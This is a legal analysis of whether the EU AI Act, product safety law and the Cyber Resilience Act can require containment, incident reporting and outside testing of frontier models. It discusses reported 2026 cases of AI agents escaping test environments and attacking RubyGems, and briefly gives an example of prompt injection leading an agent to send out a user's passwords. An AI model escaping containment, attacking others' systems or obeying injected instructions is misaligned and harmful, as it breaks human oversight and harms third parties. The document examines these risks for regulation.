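The Code of Practice is more explicit. Its signatories agree to manage systemic risks throughout the model's lifecycle, including development before the model reaches the market. This is useful evidence of what the Commission expects, but a voluntary code cannot extend the Act's scope.

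### Never released, released later, or updated

A model that the developer never releases is the hardest to bring within the Act, because it never reaches the market in the ordinary sense and the word "development" does not extend the Act to it. The Commission would have to rely on Recital 97 and show that the developer used, in the EU, a system built on the model, or persuade a court to accept the very broad reading of "placing on the market".

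The Commission has a better case if the developer later releases the model. Once the model is on the EU market, the AI Office can demand documents about its training and testing, and can ask what the provider did about risks that appeared during development. A company that plans to sell in Europe therefore has good reason to act as if the duties applied from the start. But if an incident happened before release, the company could still argue that the model did not yet meet the definition in Article 3(63), so it had no duty to report the incident at the time.

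The Commission's argument that the Act applies before release is strongest for a new version of a released model. The exclusions for prototypes and testing both end when a model reaches the market. If the developer has trained the released model further, the Commission can argue that it is still the same model, and the Code already requires signatories to describe the different versions they sell or use. Starting again with a new large training run probably creates a new model, even if the developer keeps the old product name. There will be disputes about models that fall between these two cases, especially when a modest amount of extra training greatly increases capabilities.

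### The Commission's reading

The Commission told Soares that providers must assess and reduce a model's systemic risks "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Pre-training is the main stage of training and usually the most expensive. On the Commission's reading, duties can apply months before anybody outside the company uses the model.

The Commission has also published guidelines on the scope of the duties for general-purpose models. They are a good indication of how the AI Office will enforce the Act, but they do not bind the courts. If a developer challenges a fine, the EU courts may decide that the Commission has interpreted the Act too broadly.

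Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, sees no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to models still in testing. He told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around concepts such as placing on the market, which are hard to apply when an unreleased model interacts with real systems. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, is more confident that the Commission has the powers it needs. But he describes a power to restrict or recall models on the EU market, so his answer does not really address Gori's doubt about unreleased ones.

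A Commission official has described the Act's reach more narrowly than the lifecycle statement does. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports the official as saying that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. The official gave Hugging Face as an example.

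These two positions are difficult to reconcile. If the duties begin with pre-training, they already apply during a test, whether or not the model escapes. The official may have been describing a policy of enforcing the duties only after something goes wrong, which would be a sensible use of a small staff. But the official's position is weak as a statement of law, because a break-in is not a supply in the course of a commercial activity, and it is hard to see how else an escape could place a model on the market. The Commission might argue instead that the model's output was used in the EU, but the victim of a cyberattack does not "use" the output in any normal sense, and the provision on output covers systems rather than models.

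### The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission's requests for information also suggest that the AI Office regards containment as part of a provider's existing duties. The first safety requests included questions about whether models run in environments they cannot break out of, Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. They went to about ten companies with the most advanced models, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient, according to Constantin.

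On 6 November, the AI Office sent both companies more specific questions. According to ECO, it asked how many incidents had happened, which had occurred in Europe and which models were responsible. Uuk adds that the office asked how the companies had changed their safety practices, and about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the companies had reported incidents but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press.

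Two of these questions matter for the legal argument. The identity of the model determines whether the Commission is dealing with a released model, a new version or a model no customer has seen. The location of the harm would matter under the narrower theory, in which the Act applies once an escaped model affects the EU market. By asking both, the Commission has avoided committing itself to one theory. The companies have not conceded any legal point by answering, since a developer with other models on sale in Europe has good reason to cooperate with its regulator.

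Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies, possibly in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. Bloomberg's unnamed sources said the incidents could amount to a failure to assess risk during internal research, despite the research exemptions. This is probably the Commission's best argument, at least for models that the companies later released. It could accept that the test was exempt and still fault the provider for not managing a risk that the test revealed.

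### The five example duties before release

The table gives a rough judgement of how far the Act supports each duty before the new model or version goes on sale.

| Duty | New version of a released model | New model, released later | Model never released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent testing before release | Arguable | Arguable | Absent |
| Reporting of incidents during testing | Fairly secure if the harm is serious | Arguable | Mostly absent |
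| Containment and security | Fairly secure | Arguable | Mostly absent |
| Prior authorisation of training | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Obedience to an order to halt | Fairly secure for supply in the EU, doubtful for training | Arguable for supply, doubtful for training | Absent in most cases |

"Mostly absent" allows for the Recital 97 argument, which could bring in an unreleased model that staff use in the EU.

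Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the Act obliges developers of very capable models to use external experts for testing, but Article 55 does not specify who must carry out the evaluation.

Even if an incident falls within the Act's scope, it must be serious to require reporting, and Euractiv notes that the law is not entirely clear about how serious. The RubyGems attack disrupted a service for four days, which might not count as serious harm to property under the Act, although it fits the Code's category of cybersecurity breaches better. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that the German wiki incident fits neither the Code's category for security breaches nor the one for serious harm. OpenAI treated it as misalignment, meaning behaviour that the developers did not intend.

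The Code does make it harder for signatories to claim they did not know about a serious incident. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), signatories must monitor media reports, research papers and incident databases for serious incidents, and their incident reports must set out the chain of events and the root cause.

For containment, the Commission can rely on both the duty to reduce systemic risks and the cybersecurity duty. The first fits better when a model attacks somebody else, because cybersecurity mainly means protecting the model and its servers from outsiders.

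An order to halt is the least certain of the duties the Act might support. The Commission could arguably use its power to restrict a model's supply to block a first release, but it could stop a training run only if doing so counted as a measure to reduce risk. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggested to Soares that regulators could require limits on a model's internet access until its developer fixes the safety problems. He also warned that a provider can respond to a market restriction by saying it has shut down the model and is using a different one. If the replacement is still in testing, the Commission will have to establish again that the Act applies to it.

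## What can the Commission add without a new law?

According to its answers to common questions, the European Commission can adapt certain parts of the AI Act itself, such as the computation threshold for systemic-risk models, although in general only Parliament and the Council can amend the Act. The Commission also has powers over the criteria for designating a model, the documents a frontier developer must keep and some technical details of the developer's duties.

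| Power | What it can change | Who can block it | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated act on thresholds (Article 51) | The 10^25 threshold, and the benchmarks and indicators for high-impact capabilities | Parliament or Council | Drafting, then usually 3 to 6 months |
| Delegated act on designation (Article 52) | The criteria for designating a model | Parliament or Council | As above |
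| Delegated act on documentation (Article 53) | What a developer must document and how it calculates the figures | Parliament or Council | As above |
| Approval of a code (Article 56(6)) | Nothing, since the power ended on 27 July 2026 | Formerly, a committee of member states | No longer available |
| Common rules (Article 56(9)) | The detail of the duties in Articles 53 and 55, if there is no adequate code | A committee of member states | No fixed period; probably several months |
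| Harmonised standard (Article 40) | The technical methods that create a presumption of compliance | The standards bodies, by refusing or failing to agree | Usually years |
| Common specification (Article 41) | The same, where a standard is missing or inadequate | A committee of member states | Several months, but only after a request for a standard has failed |
| Guidelines | The Commission's published reading of the Act | Nobody, though a court can reject the reading | As long as the Commission needs |

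### Delegated acts

The European Commission's *Article 97*, a page of its online edition of the AI Act, sets out the procedure for delegated acts. The Commission consults experts from each member state, adopts the act and notifies Parliament and the Council. Either institution then has three months to object and can extend the period by another three. If both confirm early that they won't object, the act can enter into force sooner.

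Under the Treaty, Parliament can object to a delegated act only by a majority of all its members (at least 361 of 720), and the Council only by a qualified majority. A delegated act therefore survives unless its opponents organise against it. Either institution can also revoke the Commission's power to adopt such acts at any time.

Article 51 of the AI Act allows the Commission to raise or lower the computation threshold. If it raised the threshold to 10^26 operations, fewer companies' models would be presumed to pose systemic risk, but it could still designate a dangerous model below the new threshold. It can also add benchmarks and indicators, which may be more useful. For instance, it could choose a test of autonomous hacking and treat a high score as evidence of high-impact capabilities. Any change has to reflect the state of the art, so the Commission could not easily defend a threshold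 chosen to spare a particular European company.

The European Commission's *Article 52* allows the Commission to specify and update the annex that contains the designation criteria. The Commission already considers that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. After the agent break-ins of 2026, it could make that criterion more precise, perhaps by referring to how long a model can pursue a task without human help.

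The Commission could modestly encourage outside testing by changing what developers must document. The European Commission's *Article 53* allows it to amend the lists of required information in light of technological developments. The list for systemic-risk models already includes a description of internal or external adversarial testing, where applicable. The Commission could require each developer to describe the access its outside testers had, or explain why it used no outside testers. The AI Office could then demand this information. Developers would still not have to hire outside testers.

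The Commission can use these delegated powers to change which companies have duties and what they must document, but not to add to the four duties in Article 55.

### Why the Commission cannot go further

The Treaty reserves the essential elements of a law to the legislature. The leading case is *Parliament v Council*, Case C-355/10, which the Court of Justice decided in 2012. The Council had used a power to supplement the EU's border code to adopt rules on sea patrols. These included powers for border guards to stop and search ships and to take the people on board to a country outside the EU. Parliament argued that only the legislature could make such rules, and the Court agreed.

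The Court gave two reasons that matter for AI. The rules required political choices between conflicting interests, and they interfered with people's fundamental rights so seriously that the legislature had to be involved. The Court also held that judges must be able to use objective factors to review what counts as essential, so the Commission cannot make a rule non-essential by calling it technical.

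Article 290 of the TFEU applies this limit to delegated acts. Implementing acts, under Article 291, have an even narrower function. In Parliament v Commission (C-65/13, 2014), the Court held that an implementing act may provide further detail if it follows the law's general aims and is necessary or appropriate for carrying out the law. It may not supplement or amend the law, even in a non-essential respect, so the Commission cannot use one to create a new duty.

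A form for incident reports is clearly a detail the Commission can add, while a ban on training without a permit is clearly a political choice that needs a new law. Compulsory outside evaluation is somewhere in between, which makes it a good test of the Commission's powers.

### Making outside evaluation compulsory

Signatories to the Code of Practice have agreed to use independent outside evaluators, with two exceptions, but Meta has not. The Commission might want to apply this measure to every provider of a systemic-risk model.

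#### Approving the Code

Until July 2026, the Commission could have tried to approve the Code. According to a copy on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the original Article 56(6) allowed it to approve a code by implementing act and "give it a general validity within the Union". The AI Act never explained what "general validity" meant.

On the most ambitious reading, approving the Code would have made it binding on every provider, much as some countries extend a wage agreement to employers who never signed it. On a more moderate reading, the Code would have become a benchmark for judging whatever non-signatories did instead. Or approval might only have guaranteed that authorities across the EU would accept the Code as a way to show compliance.

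The last reading is the most plausible. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, also uses the phrase "general validity" for codes of conduct, and joining those codes is voluntary. Article 53 of the AI Act also lets a provider outside an approved code show compliance by other means. That option would make no sense if approval bound everyone. *Secondary Legislation / Implementing Acts*, a list on a Portuguese government website, describes general validity as a way for providers to demonstrate compliance.

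So approval probably wouldn't have forced Meta to hire outside evaluators, and the loss of the power to approve codes matters less than it first appears. Article 53 still refers to an "approved" code, although the Commission can no longer approve one, so a non-signatory might argue that signing the Code no longer has a legal benefit. But the amending law's preamble, on EUR-Lex, confirms that providers can rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate, and a court would probably accept that reading.

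#### Adopting common rules

The power to adopt common rules survived the amendment. Holistic AI's *Article 56*, a company's copy of the amended text, shows that the Commission may use it in two situations: if nobody could finalise a code by 2 August 2025, or if the AI Office finds the code inadequate. The first did not happen, because the Code came out on 10 July 2025. The Commission would therefore have to proceed as follows:

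1. The Commission reassesses the Code, taking "utmost account" of the opinion of the board of member-state representatives, and the AI Office concludes that the Code is inadequate. It might find that the exceptions let too many developers avoid outside evaluation.
2. The Commission drafts an implementing act. This could state that a provider meets its duty to evaluate a model only if a qualified, independent evaluator takes part, and could set a minimum period for the work.
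3. A committee of member states votes on the draft. A qualified majority in favour obliges the Commission to adopt it, and a qualified majority against prevents adoption, although the Commission can revise the draft or appeal. If there is no qualified majority either way, the Commission can often go ahead, but not if the act concerns the protection of human health or safety, which this one arguably would.
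4. The Commission publishes the act, with time for developers to find evaluators.
5. The AI Office enforces it. Article 101 provides for fines for infringing the AI Act itself, so the Commission would be wise to base any fine on Article 55, as the common rules specify it.

Parliament and the Council cannot veto the draft. If either objects that the draft exceeds the Commission's powers, the Commission must review it but need not withdraw it.

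The 2026 amendment made the first step slightly easier. The AI Office and the board used to assess codes together, but now the Commission assesses them and the board advises. Even so, if the Commission found the Code inadequate, companies that had signed it in good faith would lose their simplest way to show compliance, so the Commission would need to have replacement rules ready. Developers might also be less willing to help write the next code.

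#### What a non-signatory could argue

A company such as Meta could ask the EU's General Court to annul the common rules if they affected it directly. It would normally have to do so within two months. It could also challenge the rules' validity later, when contesting a fine.

A legal challenge would probably begin with the Commission's finding that the Code is inadequate. The Commission judged the Code adequate in 2025, so a sudden reversal could look like a pretext for binding a company that had refused to sign. Meta's refusal to sign is not a defect in the Code's content, so the Commission would need evidence that the Code itself had failed, for example that evaluations under it had missed dangerous capabilities.

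The company's better argument is that the rules create a new duty. The preamble's words "as appropriate" suggest that the legislature let developers decide whether to use outside testers. Compulsory outside testing would remove that choice and force a company to give outsiders access to some of its most valuable secrets. The company could cite the sea patrols case to argue that only the legislature may decide whether safety justifies this interference with its freedom to conduct a business.

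The Commission would reply that if most leading developers use outside evaluation, it is part of the state-of-the-art evaluation that Article 55 already requires. Article 56 also lets the common rules cover the "measures, procedures and modalities" for assessing systemic risks, and the choice of evaluator fits that description.

A rule that kept the Code's exceptions would have a reasonable chance of surviving a legal challenge. A rule without exceptions would be more vulnerable, especially while qualified evaluators are scarce. The Commission would probably lose if it gave the evaluator a veto over release, because Article 55 requires a developer to evaluate its model and reduce the risks, but not to obtain anyone's consent.

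#### Using standards instead

A common specification would be slower but legally safer. It is an implementing act the Commission can use to fill a gap in harmonised standards, and under Article 41 it can cover the duties for general-purpose models. The Commission must first ask the European standards bodies for a standard. It can then adopt a specification if they refuse, miss the deadline or produce something inadequate, and no suitable standard is likely within a reasonable time.

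As with a harmonised standard, a developer that follows a common specification is presumed to comply. A developer that uses other methods must justify them as at least equivalent. Meta could still use only its own staff, but it would have to show that they were as good as independent evaluators. That would be hard, since the main advantage of outsiders is that they don't work for the developer. Because the specification leaves another way to comply, a court is less likely to see it as creating a duty.

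The delay could be long, because the standards bodies have already missed their deadline for high-risk AI systems and methods for evaluating frontier models are probably less settled. A standard could also weaken the present rules. Providers can rely on a code only until a harmonised standard is published, and the standard then creates the stronger presumption of conformity. If industry experts agreed on a lax standard for evaluations, it could displace the stricter Code. The Commission can guard against this by refusing to publish the standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, since the presumption depends on publication.

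### A biological model outside the definition

Some models might pose serious risks and still escape these rules. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) discusses ESM3, a family of AI models for designing proteins. A user gives the model partial information about a protein's sequence, three-dimensional structure or function, and the model predicts the rest. Anyone can download the smallest version, which has 1.4 billion parameters. The versions with 7 billion and 98 billion parameters are available only through the developer's interface, which includes safety filters.

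Qureshi and colleagues divide a biological attack into seven steps and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier, including the design of a pathogen and its weaponisation. They acknowledge that these ratings are subjective and cite other researchers who doubt that current biological tools add much to the real-world risk. Even if ESM3 were as dangerous as they fear, the AI Office would struggle to apply Article 55 to it.

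The duties in Article 55 apply only to general-purpose models. Under Article 3(63), such a model must display significant generality and competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. ESM3 performs several tasks, but they all involve proteins, and the AI Act doesn't specify whether generality within one field is enough. The preamble gives some support for including ESM3, because it states that models with at least a billion parameters, trained by self-supervision at scale on a large amount of data, should count as general.

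The Commission's guidelines, however, suggest that ESM3 is not a general-purpose AI model. Their indicative test is whether a model used more than 10^23 operations in training and can generate language, which they define to include making images or video from text. ESM3 takes no human language as input. The guidelines also list models of weather patterns or physical systems as examples that fall outside the definition.

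Lowering the systemic-risk threshold would not solve this. Qureshi and colleagues give a training total of 1.07 × 10^24 operations for the smallest ESM3 model, along with 771 billion training tokens. The rule of thumb gives a very different result:

6 × (1.4 × 10^9) × (7.71 × 10^11) ≈ 6.5 × 10^21 operations

That is about 165 times less, so their figure probably belongs to the largest version. Either way, ESM3 is well below 10^25.

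If the Commission lowered the threshold to 10^21, all three versions of ESM3 would exceed it but still not be covered. The threshold only creates a presumption that a *general-purpose* model has high-impact capabilities, and exceeding it does not make a specialised model general-purpose. The change would bring in a great many small language models instead.

Changing the designation criteria would fail for the same reason. They already mention biological sequences, but Article 52 lets the Commission apply them only to general-purpose models. The Commission cannot rewrite the definition by delegated act, and a court would almost certainly treat the scope of the Article 55 duties as an essential element.

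The Commission could instead interpret the existing definition more broadly and designate ESM3 individually. Qureshi and colleagues consider this the easiest short-term remedy, preferably along with revising the guidelines. If the Commission designated ESM3 before revising the guidelines, the developer could cite them against the decision. In competition cases, EU courts have generally expected the Commission to follow its published guidelines unless it gives good reasons not to.

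Even with new guidelines, the Court of Justice could decide that a protein model is too specialised to count as general-purpose. The more secure solution, which Qureshi and colleagues also propose, is for the legislature to let the Commission designate dangerous models even if they are not general-purpose.

### How far the Commission has used these powers

So far the Commission has mainly relied on guidance. It published its guidelines on general-purpose models on 18 July 2025 and a template for summarising training data six days later. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the guidelines explain what counts as placing a model on the market and when a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties.

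The threshold was still 10^25 in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, three years after the original GPT-4 showed how quickly models were growing. The Commission also appears not to have given the Code general validity before it lost the power to do so. It cannot adopt common rules to replace the Code as long as it regards the Code as adequate.

This caution has some advantages. The Commission can revise guidelines quickly if they prove mistaken, and a voluntary code lets it learn from developers before it fixes the details in law. But companies that have not signed the Code still have no binding rules on how to evaluate or secure a model.

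### The five example duties

The Commission could probably impose a form of independent testing through common rules or a common specification, and it could go further for some products. The AI Act already requires an outside conformity assessment before release for certain high-risk biometric systems. Under Article 43, the Commission can extend that requirement by delegated act to other listed high-risk uses, such as recruitment or education. The amended Article 75 puts the AI Office in charge of these assessments for many systems built on the provider's own model, with a notified body doing the work at the provider's expense. However, the examiner would check a recruitment system against the high-risk requirements and would not look for every dangerous capability in the underlying model.

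Common rules could also set deadlines for reporting serious incidents, so that Meta would be bound by the Code's time limits too. The Commission could not lower the harm required for a "serious incident", because Article 3 defines the term. It might instead require developers to document near misses as part of their risk assessment and make the records available to the AI Office. The records would reveal many of the events that a lower threshold would have made reportable, though perhaps not as quickly.

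Containment and security are better suited to this kind of rule-making. Article 55 already requires developers to reduce systemic risks and protect their models, so the Commission could specify measures such as isolated test environments, limits on internet access and protection against a defined class of attacker. The Commission would have to allow for different kinds of model, which would be easier with a common specification because a developer could justify an equivalent method. But neither instrument could extend the duties to a model that Article 2 excludes, even if testing it were dangerous.

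The Commission could not use common rules to give itself a new power to halt a model. Those rules can cover only providers' duties under Articles 53 and 55, while the Commission's power to restrict or recall a model comes from Article 93. The Commission could publish guidelines on when it would use that power, but it could not extend the power to a training run that the AI Act does not cover.

The Commission cannot require prior authorisation of training without a new law. Companies have no existing duty to obtain permission, so an implementing act would have nothing to specify. Most training also takes place before a model reaches the market, where the exclusion for development is hardest to overcome. And requiring official approval before a company can train a model involves the kind of choice between safety, innovation and commercial freedom that the Court reserves to the legislature.

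The Commission's closest option is to lower the threshold so that developers must notify it of more large models. Under its broad reading of the AI Act, some of those notices could be due before training starts, but a developer could start training the same day it sent one.

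## Can product safety and product cybersecurity law carry frontier duties?

Besides the AI Act, two EU product regulations cover software that AI companies sell in Europe, and they could fill some of the Act's gaps. The General Product Safety Regulation (GPSR), which has applied since December 2024, requires consumer products to be safe. The Cyber Resilience Act (CRA), which takes full effect in December 2027, requires hardware and software to be secure against attack. Both are based on Article 114 TFEU, and neither was written with frontier models in mind.

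### The duty to sell only safe products

Article 5 of the GPSR, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/988 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), allows companies to place or make available on the market "only safe products". A product is safe if, in normal or reasonably foreseeable use, it presents no risk or only minimal risks that are compatible with a high level of protection for consumers' health and safety. The duty also covers free products, so giving a chatbot away does not exempt a company from it.

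The manufacturer must analyse the risks before release, document them and keep the file available to the authorities for ten years, but it does not need an outside examiner. Following a published European standard creates the usual presumption of compliance. Without one, authorities consider other evidence, including the state of the art and any code of good practice on product safety in the sector. The AI Act's Code of Practice could arguably count as such a code. A manufacturer that later has reason to believe its product is dangerous must immediately correct the problem, warn consumers and inform the authorities.

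Article 6 of Regulation (EU) 2023/988 lists factors for judging a product's safety, including its "evolving, learning and predictive functionalities" and its protection against hackers. Under the preamble, a product should be safe over its entire lifespan, and a software update that substantially changes the product and affects its safety should lead to a new risk assessment. If an update gave a chatbot a long memory and a warmer manner, and some lonely users started to rely on it instead of seeing a doctor, the developer could not use a risk analysis of the old version to defend the new one.

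This example would count as a safety problem because health includes mental health. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of the EU general product safety legislative framework* (2025) tell manufacturers that a product's design should not cause depression, anxiety or poor sleep.

### Is software a product?

The GPSR defines a product as "any item, whether or not it is interconnected to other items", that is intended for consumers or likely to be used by them. The definition doesn't mention software, and lawyers disagree about whether it includes software sold on its own.

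Bird & Bird's *General Product Safety Regulation* reports that during negotiations on the regulation in January 2022, France proposed the words "any tangible or non-tangible item", partly to cover standalone software. Technology companies objected. The Disruptive Competition Project's *No, standalone software isn’t a “product”*, an industry blog post, asked whether software and a fountain pen should have to follow the same safety rules. The final text uses "any item", without "tangible or non-tangible". According to Mason Hayes & Curran, an Irish law firm, the general consensus was that software counted only as a component that affected a physical product's safety.

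The Commission disagreed. Cooley (2024), another law firm, first heard its position in oral statements, and the Commission put it in writing on 27 November 2024, 16 days before the regulation began to apply. The 2025 guidelines went further and named chatbots as an example of a product. Taylor Wessing (2025) considers the inclusion of pure software questionable given the legislative history.

The wording gives the Commission some support. "Any item" is a very broad definition, and Article 6 requires manufacturers to consider "non-embedded items" that change how another product works, which suggests that an app can be an item. But the legislature considered explicit wording on software and didn't adopt it, whereas the CRA, which it passed a year later, names software in its definition. The GPSR's labelling rules are also written for objects that can carry a serial number or at least come in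 a package.

I expect a court would side with the Commission, because EU courts usually give more weight to a law's text and purpose than to a failed amendment, but only the Court of Justice can settle the point.

### Consumer chatbots and business models

Even if software can be a product, a chatbot that runs on its developer's servers may be a service, and the GPSR excludes services. But it covers products that consumers use as part of a service. The Commission's guidelines give the example of a fitness machine in a gym, which is covered because customers operate it themselves. The Commission could argue that people operate a chatbot in much the same way. The developer could reply that customers don't operate the model, which stays in a data centre, but only receive its answers. The guidelines name chatbots without excluding hosted ones, so the Commission probably regards hosted chatbots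 as products too.

The European Commission's *EU General Product Safety Regulation Frequently asked questions (FAQ)* confirms that the GPSR does not apply to products intended exclusively for professional use, if consumers are not reasonably likely to use them. A developer that supplies its model only to companies, through a programming interface, therefore has no GPSR duties for the model.

If one of those companies uses the model to build a homework app for children, the app is a consumer product and the company is its manufacturer. The company must make the app safe, although it may know much less about the model's dangers than the developer does. The developer could still come under the GPSR if its "business" interface is open to anyone with a credit card, since hobbyists would then be likely to use it.

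### Which dangers the GPSR covers

The GPSR protects the health and safety of consumers. This suits a chatbot that encourages self-harm or gives dangerous medical advice, but it is a poor fit for the main dangers that frontier safety rules address. If a terrorist uses a model to make a biological weapon, the victims may never have used the model. A kitchen knife is also not a dangerous product merely because a criminal can stab someone with it. An authority could argue that mass harm from a model is foreseeable and that bystanders deserve protection too, but this would be a very broad reading of the regulation. The regulation would not cover an agent that steals a company's data and injures nobody.

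The AI Act narrows the GPSR's role further. The GPSR applies only to risks that no more specific EU safety law covers, and Article 55 of the AI Act covers systemic risks from the most capable models. The AI Act's preamble describes the GPSR as a "safety net" for AI systems that are not high-risk. The GPSR is therefore most useful for harm to individual users, which may be serious without being systemic.

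### Emergency measures and recalls

Article 28 of the GPSR gives the Commission a power that looks much stronger. If a product presents a serious risk to consumers, the Commission can adopt an implementing act that bans, suspends or restricts its sale across the EU. It can also set special conditions for assessing or marketing the product, such as testing samples. The act must have an end date, and in an emergency it can apply immediately.

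In principle, the Commission could use Article 28 to require outside testing of a type of consumer chatbot before any new version goes on sale. But it would have to show that it could not deal with the risk under product-specific law, and the developer would argue that the Commission could instead use its AI Act powers to restrict or recall models.

Second, Article 28 generally does not apply to products that have specific requirements under EU harmonisation law. The CRA makes an exception that lets Article 28 cover risks from products with digital elements that the CRA does not address, but not if another harmonisation law sets safety requirements for the same product. A developer would argue that the AI Act sets such requirements. The Commission could answer that the Act imposes only transparency duties for an ordinary chatbot, and that the safety duties in Article 55 apply to the model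 inside it. This answer is plausible but untested, so Article 28 is an uncertain basis for a testing regime.

Recall also works differently for software. Under the GPSR, a company that recalls a product must normally offer consumers a choice of at least two of repair, replacement and refund. A refund gives nothing to users of a free chatbot, but the developer of a hosted chatbot can switch off the dangerous version and replace it overnight. Model weights that people have downloaded are much harder to recall. The developer can stop offering the file and warn the users it can identify, but it cannot delete their copies, and some users will already have passed the file on.

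### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the CRA, covers business products as well as consumer ones. Article 3 defines a product with digital elements as "a software or hardware product and its remote data processing solutions". Remote data processing takes place at a distance, uses software that the manufacturer designed or is responsible for, and is necessary for one of the product's functions. A typical example is the server that lets someone control their heating from a phone.

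The Cyber Resilience Act lists its essential requirements in an annex. Manufacturers must assess a product's risks and, on that basis, supply it without known exploitable vulnerabilities, with secure default settings and with protection against unauthorised access. They must also fix security flaws for at least five years, unless the product is likely to be used for less time. Most manufacturers can assess their own products, but some categories, such as firewalls, need stricter procedures. Breaching the main duties can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

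These requirements apply from 11 December 2027, but the reporting duties began on 11 September 2026. cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026), a page from an independent guide to the law, confirms that the dates have not changed and that the EU's reporting platform opened on time. If a manufacturer learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product, it must:

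- send an early warning within 24 hours;
- send a fuller notification within 72 hours;
- send a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available.

For other severe security incidents, the first two deadlines are the same and the final report is due a month after the second. The first two are shorter than the five days that the Code of Practice allows for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach. All three deadlines also apply to products that were on the market before December 2027.

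### Downloads, agents and hosted models

A developer that publishes a model's weights for anyone to download might argue that the weights file alone is not software, because the CRA defines software in terms of computer code and a weights file is mostly a long list of numbers. That argument is weaker if the download includes the code needed to run the model, as it often does.

The developer could also rely on the lenient rules for free and open-source software. According to *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), the law firm Orrick's summary of the Commission's guidance, such software is generally not "placed on the market". But it can count as placed on the market if the supplier uses it to make money from other products or services, which is a common reason for an AI company to give a model away. Many "open" models also have licences that restrict their use, so the models may not meet the CRA's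 definition of open source.

If the CRA does apply, it requires the download to be safe for the person who installs it. It addresses, for example, the danger that some file formats can hide malicious code that runs when a user loads the model. But it does not clearly require the developer to stop users from removing the model's safeguards, which is the main worry about publishing the weights of a very capable model.

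A coding agent that users install on their own computers is a much clearer case. The program is a software product, and if it depends on a model running on the same developer's servers, the model's processing is part of the product too. If a company sells a similar agent that uses another developer's model, the agent is covered but the model probably isn't, because the CRA's preamble excludes cloud services designed and developed outside the manufacturer's responsibility. The same model can therefore fall inside or outside the CRA depending on who wrote the program that calls it.

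The CRA's rule against known vulnerabilities is also hard to apply to agents. An attacker can hide instructions in a web page, and an agent that reads the page may follow them and send the attacker its user's passwords. Developers know about this weakness and have not fully solved it, so a literal reading of the CRA might keep every such agent off the market. Under the more sensible reading, the developer must reduce the risk to an appropriate level, for example by limiting which files the agent can open. Orrick notes that manufacturers cannot set this level according to their own risk tolerance or costs, and may have to change what the product does if they cannot make it secure enough.

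A model that people use only through a website normally falls outside the CRA, because the guidance generally excludes software that runs remotely. However, if the developer also offers a phone app that needs the model, the preamble brings the supporting service within scope. There seems to be no safety reason to treat the browser and the app differently. The difference arises because the CRA regulates products, while cloud services come under a separate directive on network security.

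### Insecure products and capable attackers

The CRA mainly addresses insecure products rather than products that are good at attacking other people's systems. Its preamble describes the danger that attackers will use a weak product to get into a network, and most of its essential requirements protect the product itself, its data and its users.

A security company can lawfully sell software that tests networks by attacking them. Under the CRA, the company must secure the software against hijacking by outsiders, but it does not have to limit the software's ability to attack. The same reasoning applies to a frontier model. A coding agent could resist every hijacking attempt and still break into a bank's servers when its user asks.

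During the 2026 testing incidents, OpenAI's agents attacked RubyGems through a previously unknown flaw in RubyGems itself. If agents did this to a commercial product, the CRA's reporting duty would fall first on that product's manufacturer. That duty also depends on evidence that a "malicious actor" exploited the flaw, and lawyers could argue about whether an agent that nobody told to attack is one.

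There are two partial exceptions. The first is an essential requirement to minimise a product's negative impact on the availability of services provided by other devices or networks. A developer might therefore have to stop its agent from flooding a website with requests, but a requirement about availability does not clearly cover data theft.

The other exception, Article 57, is more promising. It lets national authorities act against a product that meets all the CRA's requirements but still presents a significant cybersecurity risk, along with a risk to people's health, essential services or certain other public interests. An authority could argue that an installed agent capable of disabling hospitals presents such a risk, and order the developer to withdraw it. The developer would reply that the risk must come from a weakness in the product, but the wording doesn't clearly say so, which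 gives the authority a reasonable argument. Still, authorities can use this power only on one product at a time, after an evaluation, and developers could not easily work out from it what they must do in advance.

### Testing a model that has no fixed purpose

More generally, the methods of product law may not suit general-purpose models at all. The legal scholars Marco Almada and Nicolas Petit discuss a related problem in *The EU AI Act* (2025). They argue that the AI Act uses product safety methods to protect fundamental rights, although the two kinds of law work differently. Product safety law depends on technical requirements that engineers can define and check in advance, such as how hot a kettle's handle may get. Protecting rights, however, often means weighing competing interests in a particular case, for example to decide whether a bank treated a loan applicant fairly.

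Frontier safety lies between these examples. Its main aim, preventing deaths and large-scale damage, is close to the traditional aim of product safety. Some of its risks can also be roughly measured. For example, an evaluator can test whether a model breaks into a simulated company network. But there is no comparable test for whether humans could lose control of a model, and judging harmful manipulation involves many of the same disputes about values as judging fairness. Almada and Petit's argument therefore applies to some frontier risks much more than to others.

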